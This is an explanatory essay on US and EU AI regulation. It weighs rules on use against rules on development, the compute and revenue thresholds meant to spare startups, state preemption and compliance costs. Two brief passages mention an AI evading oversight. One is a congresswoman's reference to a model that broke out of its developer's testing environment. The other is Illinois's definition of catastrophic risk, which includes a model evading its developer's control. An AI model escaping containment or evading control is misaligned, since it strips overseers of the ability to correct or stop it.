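# Regulating how AI is used or how it is built, and the dispute over thresholds that exempt startups

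## How AI models are built and sold, and which laws are in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation governs how companies build AI systems and how people use them. A rule on use sets a duty or penalty for what someone does with a system. Such a rule could punish a lender whose software rejects applicants because of their race, or a caller who clones a voice to commit fraud. A rule on development covers the work of training, testing, securing or releasing a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. For example, it might require a company, before selling a new model, to check whether the model can help with biological weapons.

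In the United States, the debate over the two approaches has centered on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The dispute is over what the law should regulate and whom it should exempt.

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. California, New York and Illinois have since put duties on developers instead.

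The parties to the dispute over thresholds agree that startups should be spared. When the AI developer Anthropic endorsed California's law, it praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the main federal bill, likewise said that the bill reaches a handful of companies and leaves startups alone, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). a16z, which calls startups and small technology companies "Little Tech", wants them spared too. The parties disagree about whether a carve-out, an exemption written into the law, can achieve this. Most carve-outs rest on a threshold, a number such as an amount of computing or revenue above which a duty applies.

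### From training run to product

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the process that sets those numbers.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer (the party that trains the model) gathers an enormous body of text, code and images and processes it on thousands of chips, in its own data center or one rented from a cloud company. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text but still follows instructions poorly. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on selected data, such as thousands of good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program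 or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

Before customers see the model, the developer's own staff test it and often use it to write code or run experiments. Lawmakers have begun to treat this internal use as a separate source of risk. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor of the federal bill, pointed to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

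The developer then releases the model in one of two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface that other companies' software calls, which lets it watch for abuse and cut off customers. Or it can publish the weights and lose that control.

Most people use AI models through products made by companies other than the model's developer. Suppose a startup with twelve employees sells contract-review software to law firms. It pays a frontier developer for each request to a model, and adds its own instructions, a document search and an interface for the results. The startup is the deployer, the party that offers the model in a product or service, and a lawyer who runs a lease through the software is the user. If the startup also fine-tunes a published model on ten thousand old contracts, it has done some training itself, and whether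 it is legally a developer depends on the statute's definitions. A single company can also fill all three roles, as OpenAI does when it trains models, offers them in ChatGPT and has staff who use them.

In SB 315, "deploy" means letting outsiders use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into their own software. The duties that follow fall on the company that trained the model. This causes some confusion, because a startup may be a deployer in the ordinary policy sense and still have no duties under the law, despite its many references to deployment.

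### Compute, distillation and open weights

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.3. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days and a tenth of that, 10^25, in under 12 days. The legal thresholds apply to this total, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which measures a chip's speed.

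Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A company might put a million questions to a frontier model, save the answers and train a small model to imitate them. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. Developers often forbid this in their terms of service. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, calls for official channels through which developers can report unauthorized attempts.

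An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Anyone with enough hardware can download such a model, run it privately and fine-tune it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### What triggers a law, and what the law then requires

Each of the laws in dispute has a trigger, which determines which companies it covers, and duties those companies must meet. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a separate argument about each, and someone could accept the first without the second. It proposes that features of a company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, should trigger regulation of frontier AI. It also argues that the rules themselves should often concern the developer's procedures and activities.

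Critics often attack a law's trigger by pointing to its duties, or the reverse. The objection that compute is a poor measure of danger applies to a trigger, and it leaves open whether a company covered by the law should publish a safety plan. Critics who say audits cost too much are objecting to a duty, and a legislature could respond by dropping the audit or by raising the trigger so that only rich companies pay for one.

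New York's legislature changed both the threshold and the duties in its RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). The bill first applied to models with more than 10^26 operations of training compute and more than $100 million in compute costs, but the final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also removed a requirement to hire third-party evaluators, according to CSIS. Illinois kept California's trigger but added a yearly outside audit, so a large developer can be covered under the same definition in each state but face more requirements in Illinois.

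The exemption in these state laws is also only partial. In Illinois, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" whatever its revenue. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also provide the published safety framework, the audit and the internal-use summaries. A company whose models all stay below the compute threshold has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

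It can also be unclear what a law requires of the companies it covers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes how OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of open-source software. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Lowering the compute threshold would not resolve that uncertainty.

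Some of the numbers in these statutes define harm and don't affect who must comply. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form does not count. Halving the figure of 50 would change what companies have to look for without bringing any more companies under the law.

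### The laws and bills

CSIS traces the American compute thresholds to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold of 10^26 operations has appeared in almost every American measure since.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
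| EU AI Act (June 2024) | In force; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the European Commission can also designate models | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed September 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute cost; separate figures for fine-tuned versions | Safety protocol, outside audit, ability to shut the model down |
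| California SB 53 (September 2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership filings with the state |
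| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | As in SB 53 | As in RAISE, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft; its frontier-model part led to the FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations and more than $50 million in revenue; fuller duties above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, audits by licensed verifiers every six months |
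| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Before House committees | More than 10^26 operations; higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; audits and licensed verifiers for larger companies; emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft bill (leaked October 2026) | Not introduced; the company is revising it | In the framework behind it: more than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Checks by registered evaluators; the government needs a court order to block a model |

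SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state measures. It put obligations on developers, auditors and companies that rent out computing power, and its shutdown requirement drew some of the fiercest opposition. Its author, California state senator Scott Wiener, then wrote the much lighter SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

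Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the mandatory yearly audit as the requirement that goes beyond the other two states' laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as already a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide.

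Congress has passed nothing comparable. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary arrangement under which companies can give the government early access to their models. In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward its threshold. Unlike the state laws, it also excludes companies with $50 million or less in revenue from its definition of a frontier developer.

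The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, removes that floor from the bottom tier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes duties that grow with company size and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90. The bill would also displace the three state laws in the areas it covers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists no action after its referral to two House committees on the day of introduction. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

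Politico published Anthropic's draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or to them, though he credits the draft with better security provisions than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino says the draft puts the company's June framework into legislative language, and he promises to revise the wording on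 state law. He defends the test for blocking a model, harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, as taken directly from California law, but concedes that it is probably time to re-evaluate it. The main criticisms he set out to answer did not include which developers the bill should cover.

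## What separates a rule on use from a rule on development

Rules on use cover what someone does with an AI system, and rules on development cover training, testing, securing or releasing a model. A rule's type depends on which act would break it. A swindler breaks a fraud law by deceiving a victim, while a developer breaks a testing rule by skipping the test, even if the model never harms anyone.

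People often confuse the question of what conduct a rule covers with two others. One is who bears the duty: the developer, the deployer or the user. The other is when the law steps in, which may be before any harm (through tests, filings and approvals) or afterward (through penalties and lawsuits). Someone who calls for regulating use and not development may therefore want to place the burden on the person who misuses a model instead of the company that built it, to punish harm instead of trying to prevent it, or only to have statutes prohibit specific misdeeds without regulating engineering. A legislature could adopt any one of these without the others.

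The podcast notes to a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* argue that lawmakers should focus on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and public information already allow. They describe rules on development as hard to define, easy to evade and quick to go out of date. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* nevertheless includes both kinds of rule. It asks Congress to consider a light rule on development, which would require developers of all but the less powerful base models to disclose who built a model, when it was released, what period its training data cover and what it is for. It would also require AI services to give parents controls over teenagers' accounts and to prepare protocols for users who talk of suicide. These are rules on use, but they apply before anyone is harmed.

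### Two clear cases and six hard ones

If a criminal clones a man's voice and uses it to persuade his mother to wire $40,000, the fraud statute applies just as it would to a human mimic on the telephone. It punishes the criminal for the deception after it happens. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would set maximum fines for fraud committed with AI's help, at $1 million for mail or wire fraud and $2 million for bank fraud. Those penalties punish the fraud and place no duty on the model's developer.

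Suppose a statute requires a developer to pause a training run halfway and test whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The duty falls on the developer, applies before any harm occurs, and concerns training itself. The developer would break the law by skipping the test even if it deleted the model the next day.

In both of these cases, who, when and what all point the same way. In the harder ones they often don't.

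| Rule | Who bears it | When it applies | Conduct it names | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud statute applied to AI-made fraud | User | After harm | Deceiving a victim | Use |
| Duty to test a model before training ends | Developer | Before harm | Training and testing | Development |
| Deployer's duty to assess impacts | Deployer | Before harm | Using a system to make decisions about people | Use |
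| Product liability for a design defect | Developer or seller | After harm | Designing the model or product | Development, though only an injury brings it into play |
| Limits on a developer's use of its own unreleased model | Developer, acting as user | Usually before harm | Running the model | Use |
| Ban on releasing a model judged dangerous | Developer | Before harm | Release | Development |
| Limits on publishing model weights | Developer | Before harm | Release | Development |
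| Duty to build in safeguards against sexual images of minors | Developer | Before harm | Training the model, or running an image service, depending on the wording | Development if it names the model, use if it names the service |

A requirement to conduct impact assessments is a rule on use. An employer, for example, might have to study how a résumé-screening tool treats older applicants before switching it on. People who wanted rules on use because they expected punishment after the fact will see this as the sort of advance paperwork they hoped to avoid. Others doubt that it goes far enough. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that only rules that reach the developer can deal with algorithmic discrimination, because deployers cannot see a model's training data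 or change its weights. That claim is too strong, since an employer that finds bias can change the cutoff score, buy another tool or go back to reading résumés. But ARI has a point about evidence, because the developer often holds the records that would explain why the tool rejects people.

**Product liability.** These suits follow an alleged harm, but they can examine decisions made during development. In many US states, a court hearing a design-defect claim considers whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, the evidence could include how the developer trained it. Someone who cares mainly about timing will group such suits with rules on use, and a16z does roughly that when it leaves tort claims to the states. (It also wants judges in negligence cases to consider a defendant's good-faith safeguards,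 by the standards of its industry and size.) But people who focus on the conduct being judged tend to see a rule on development, because a developer that keeps losing these suits will change how it builds models.

**Internal use.** When a developer's engineers run an unreleased model to write code, the company is both developer and user, so asking who bears the duty does not show whether a rule governs use or development. Running a model is use, but an ordinary rule on use would have no customer or outside deployer to regulate, and lawmakers concerned about internal use have addressed it in laws aimed at developers, as Illinois did with its internal-use summaries. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) avoids having to classify internal use as one or the other. Its emergency orders could suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use separately, and could apply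 only to particular people or purposes.

**Release and open weights.** One reason to count release as development is that a developer decides on it before outsiders have used the model. It is also fair to group release with selling and distributing, because it puts a product on the market. The disagreement is sharper over a ban on releasing open weights, because the case for the ban rests on use. Supporters argue that a model is dangerous mostly because of what people might do with it, and opponents can reply that the law should then punish those people.

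That reply matters more when a model's weights are published, because any duty on the developer has to come before publication. Afterward, the law can act only on those who hold the weights. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would by default cover fine-tuned versions of the model it names and later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights before the order would apparently be free to keep using them.

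ARI regards duties to safeguard against sexual images of minors as development rules by definition, because in its view a company can comply only by training the model differently. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can block many such images by screening requests and checking outputs, without changing the weights. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it can delete those filters, so the safeguard has to be in the weights, and even there further fine-tuning may remove it. The same duty could therefore in practice regulate an online service in one case and a training run in the other.

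### Why the line has legal force

In the United States, these classifications could decide whether a state law survives. Congress has debated since at least 2025 whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. A budget package that year included a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

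The draft Great American AI Act is narrower and depends on the line between use and development. For three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States would keep their generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, and laws on activities that occur at or after a model's deployment, including its distribution and use.

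The word "any" matters for startups because the draft's preemption clause has no size threshold, while its own duties apply only above its compute and revenue thresholds. The draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the result. A small company that fine-tunes a small model would therefore face no state rules on development and no federal ones in their place.

Some effects of the draft's preemption of state laws are fairly certain. A document from Representative Trahan's office, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), listed as preempted a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. It described the three state frontier laws as "federalized," though the draft doesn't distinguish that from preemption. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the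 law firm DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to survive. The outcome is less certain for the many state laws that, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, don't neatly separate development from deployment, for example because they require documentation before a hiring tool goes into service.

#### The dispute over child-safety laws

Critics worry most about rules that protect children by placing duties on developers. ARI fears that the draft would nullify state laws against chatbots that encourage self-harm and against AI-made sexual images of children. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the legal argument for a version of this fear. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so there is no direct precedent. Bullock thinks courts may apply a functional test, which considers what a law does in practice as well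 as what it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to slaughterhouses because it effectively regulated their operations. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbot operators might count as a rule on development if they could realistically obey it only by changing how a model is trained.

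Bullock's conclusions are more careful than ARI's. He thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that, among other things, forbids developing an AI system with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. He says only that it might preempt the chatbot laws of Idaho and other states.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, argues that he misread the draft by leaving out the word "model." The draft defines a model as a set of weights. Most state laws regulate AI systems, which are products built around models, and a company can develop a system without training a model. The Texas law covers systems and bars the state's attorney general from seeking civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. Idaho's law places its duties on whoever offers a chatbot to the public and expressly shields the developer of the underlying model from liability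 for another company's violation. An operator could meet those duties with disclosures, filters, account settings and referrals to crisis services.

The reply is convincing about Idaho, and it shows that ARI's list of endangered laws is too long. It is less convincing when it treats model development as the business of a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars, because the draft's definition covers everyone who fine-tunes a model. It also leaves open how a court would treat a law that operators really could obey only through training. A state that required developers to keep abuse images out of their training data would be regulating model development on either reading, and the draft would preempt that requirement, so the critics' worry is sound for rules of that kind.

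The draft defines deployment as making a model available for use or copying, so a state ban on releasing a dangerous model, or on publishing its weights, looks like a law on deployment that states may keep. But the draft counts a developer's pre-deployment decision about whether a model meets a safety threshold as development. A state might therefore be able to forbid a release but not to make the developer carry out the evaluation that the ban depends on.

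Whether states could regulate a developer's internal use of a model depends on what counts as deployment. The preemption section's definition does not mention third parties, though elsewhere the draft defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to one. If giving a model to the developer's own engineers counts as deployment, states could regulate what happens after that. Otherwise, internal use may fall among the pre-deployment acts that the draft bars states from regulating. Ordinary design-defect suits would survive as common-law remedies, but a new state statute making developers liable for how they train their models might not.

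#### The narrower clause in the FRONTIER Act

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three listed areas, rather than in development generally: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to that risk, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is meant to target the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The clause has no three-year expiry.

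The bill largely addresses the concern about child safety. It expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harms from the use of AI systems, including laws on sexually explicit content, self-harm and age verification. It also preserves state regulation of deployers and users, but only if the state places no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. The provision on minors has no such condition, so a child-safety rule aimed at developers should remain in force.

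The incident-reporting category covers safety and security incidents in general, so it could displace state reporting rules unrelated to catastrophe. Both measures protect "generally applicable" laws, a phrase that may have come from constitutional cases on religious freedom. A Just Security article on the White House's preemption plans warns that courts may interpret the phrase in ways legislators did not expect. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objects to the preemption of state safeguards.

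#### a16z's division of labor

The split a16z proposes between Congress and the states is much like the June draft's. The firm would have Congress regulate model development because models inevitably cross state lines. It would leave to state law harmful uses in areas such as consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health, and states might take the lead in fields they traditionally govern, such as insurance and education.

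The argument from interstate commerce is partly persuasive. A developer can hardly train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's rule on training would in effect govern everybody's model. But this is a reason to have one national rule on development, not to remove state rules before that rule exists or in areas it doesn't cover. Bullock would accept replacing each state frontier law with a federal equivalent. He objects to the draft's broader scope because states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and the clause would also block any laws they might otherwise enact through 2029 in response to more capable models.

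### The EU's two tracks

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for uses of AI and for general-purpose models, and one product can come under both.

The track for uses starts from what a system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions at work. It then lists high-risk uses, among them hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and border control. The company that builds a system for one of these must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible, all before selling it. The organization that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs. Some users have to do more: public bodies, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, must assess the effects on people's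 fundamental rights before first use. (The Act scheduled most of the high-risk duties for August 2026, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.)

This track regulates development as well as use. A system's intended use triggers it, but many of the duties concern how the builder designs and trains the system. An American preemption clause would be hard to apply to such a law, since a requirement to check the training data of a hiring tool is triggered by use but regulates development.

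The other track applies to general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The requirements are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Developers of models above the Act's compute threshold have further duties on systemic risk, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. This notice can be due while the model is still being trained.

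Suppose a startup in Lyon builds a résumé-screening product on a frontier model that it accesses through a programming interface, and sells the product to a supermarket chain. The frontier developer has the duties for general-purpose models, the startup has the duties for builders of high-risk systems, and the supermarket has the duties for users of those systems. The startup's duties don't depend on how much compute it uses, because the rules for high-risk systems have no compute threshold. The line between use and development would decide which level of government may act in the United States, but it does not under the Act. The Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on either, unless it expressly allows them, as it does for national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

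## The argument that punishing misuse protects startups

a16z's preference for rules on use rests partly on a claim about competition. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, made the case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), a short essay that came out as state legislatures opened their January sessions. It comes down to five premises:

1. Governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, not by how companies make it.
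2. Existing law already forbids most of the harm that people can do with AI.
3. Rules on development impose costs that are largely fixed. A company needs the lawyers, tests and filings whether it has seven employees or ten thousand.
4. Fixed costs weigh more on small companies than on large ones.
5. Rules on development do not themselves protect consumers, because a criminal who uses AI is just as liable without them.

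Perault concludes that lawmakers should punish harmful conduct and leave model building alone. The strongest argument for this approach is that it offers the most protection for the least damage to competition. A penalty for fraud costs an honest startup almost nothing, whereas every company covered by a testing or filing duty must pay to comply, honest or not, and the smallest companies spend the largest share of their money doing so. If the penalty protects people at least as well, a legislature that wants new companies to challenge the big ones should choose the penalty.

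The argument allows for gaps in current law. Perault wants technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies, and would accept new laws that respond to demonstrated risks and whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including harm to competition. Two months later, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) added in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* that lawmakers should look for gaps in existing law and fill them.

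### Hammers, protocols and medicines

Perault compares AI to hammers, computers and internet protocols. The law punishes someone who attacks a neighbor with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. No single law dictates how to build a computer. In the 1990s Congress encouraged the internet's growth without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data, or the protocols for websites and email. Anyone could build on these protocols, and people who broke the law were held liable.

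The examples are mostly accurate. Computers are a partial exception, since federal rules limit the radio interference they may emit and manufacturers must show compliance before sale. Encryption is a bigger exception, because for much of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon, regardless of the buyer's purpose. a16z uses that dispute in its own argument against regulating development. The episode is better evidence against such rules than for them, because programmers abroad could write the same software.

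The federal government regulates how some other products are designed or made. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacturer's production system. Carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, while the states license drivers and punish speeding. Perault's first premise therefore describes much of information technology but is false of technology in general. Cars also show that a government can regulate both manufacture and use.

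Lawmakers treated medicines differently from hammers for reasons that matter for AI. A hammer is dangerous mainly when someone uses it maliciously or carelessly, and anyone can see what it will do. A bad medicine harms patients even when they take it exactly as directed, and neither they nor their doctors can detect the fault by looking at the pill. The manufacturer is best placed to run the trials that would reveal it.

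Some AI harms come from misuse, as when a swindler clones a voice, and the hammer analogy supports punishing the swindler. But other harms occur when a tool is used as intended. A résumé screener may mark down older applicants without the employer noticing, unless someone tests it. The analogy gives no reason to exempt the screener's maker from testing.

The medicine analogy has a weakness too. The FDA judges a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, whereas a general-purpose model might draft a lease or debug software, and no regulator could test every use. That favors attaching at least some duties to particular applications, as American law already does in medicine. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points to FDA guidance on AI in medical devices. Such rules depend on a product's intended use, but they can still require a small company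 to prove that its product works before it earns anything.

### How much existing law covers

Fraud is the easiest case for Perault's argument, since the federal wire-fraud statute already covers a swindle with a cloned voice. The difficulty is catching swindlers, because one person with a voice model can call thousands of families from another country. Creating new crimes would not help the police find that person. Perault is right to ask for more enforcement capacity, which would put no burden on startups.

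Hiring discrimination is also illegal already, but its victims often cannot tell that it has happened. Federal law forbids intentional discrimination and, in many cases, hiring practices that screen out a protected group without a good business reason, even unintentionally. The law can also apply to software vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue the theory that the vendor of a screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. But an applicant has to suspect the tool before she can sue over it, and a form rejection gives her no reason to. An April 2025 executive order also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional discrimination, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs.

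The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people rights to learn about and dispute the information that lenders relied on. Lenders must send notices under the law even if they have treated everyone fairly, so a rule on use can impose paperwork on companies that have done nothing wrong.

Sexual deepfakes exposed a gap in existing law. Perault's essay lists sharing intimate images without consent among the crimes for which AI is no excuse. When he wrote it, however, no federal criminal statute specifically covered a fake nude image of an adult, and state laws differed on whether the image had to be real. Three months later, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Perault was too confident that existing law covered this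 harm, but a rule on use was enough to close the gap in the criminal law.

Nobody has shown what share of AI harms existing law covers. In a letter quoted by The Gazette, the US Chamber of Commerce objected that Colorado passed its 2024 AI act without a comprehensive analysis of gaps in existing law. Perault's essay has no such analysis either, so its claim that existing law covers most AI harms is a plausible guess.

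Another objection is that old laws work badly when officials stretch them. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare this to the shortcuts programmers take to ship software on time, which make every later change harder. They describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, competition and data protection.

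Their examples do little to weaken the claim about fraud, since applying a fraud statute to a cloned voice does not stretch the statute. They are stronger evidence against the idea that developers stay free if legislators pass no new laws. A government that wants to stop a model but has no law for that purpose may use one written for something else, and a startup has fewer contacts in Washington than OpenAI to help it negotiate a way out.

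Federal agencies now also have less room to adapt their statutes. Amon (2024) explains in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* adds that the Supreme Court has warned agencies against finding sweeping new powers in old statutes. These limits constrain an agency that wants to apply a 1970s consumer law to a chatbot, but not a prosecutor with a plain case of fraud.

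### What compliance costs a small company

The premises about fixed costs have the best evidence. Ramaswamy and his colleagues note that some startups employ no lawyer. Perault said in a podcast from the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) that some startups struggle to find anyone to join a policy call with one of their investors.

Official estimates also support this argument. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost, which is a burden but not a prohibitive one. The study behind the assessment estimated that a company without a quality-management system (written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000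 a year to maintain it. New companies usually lack such a system, while an established maker of medical devices already has one.

California's 2019 estimate for its consumer privacy law assumed initial compliance costs of $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. Large companies pay more in total because they have more systems to change, but their costs don't rise in proportion to their size.

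Two hypothetical companies, one with 7 employees and the other with 10,000, each spend $200,000 a year per employee on payroll. In the first scenario, a rule costs each company $350,000, roughly the price of a lawyer and part of an engineer's time. In the second, they pay the amounts in California's estimate.

| | 7 employees | 10,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payroll | $1.4 million | $2 billion |
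| **Same bill for both** | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| Per employee | $50,000 | $35 |
| Share of payroll | 25% | 0.02% |
| **Bill that varies with size** | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Per employee | about $7,100 | $200 |
| Share of payroll | 3.6% | 0.1% |

The small company pays about 1,400 times as much per employee if the bills are identical, and about 36 times as much using California's figures. The second comparison is more realistic, and it still supports Perault's argument.

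Studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, show how such costs can affect a market. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, which the law was meant to discourage, so not all of these losses necessarily count as harm. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that just after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and similar services. The market for these services became 17 percent more concentrated, as large suppliers gained share relative to small ones.

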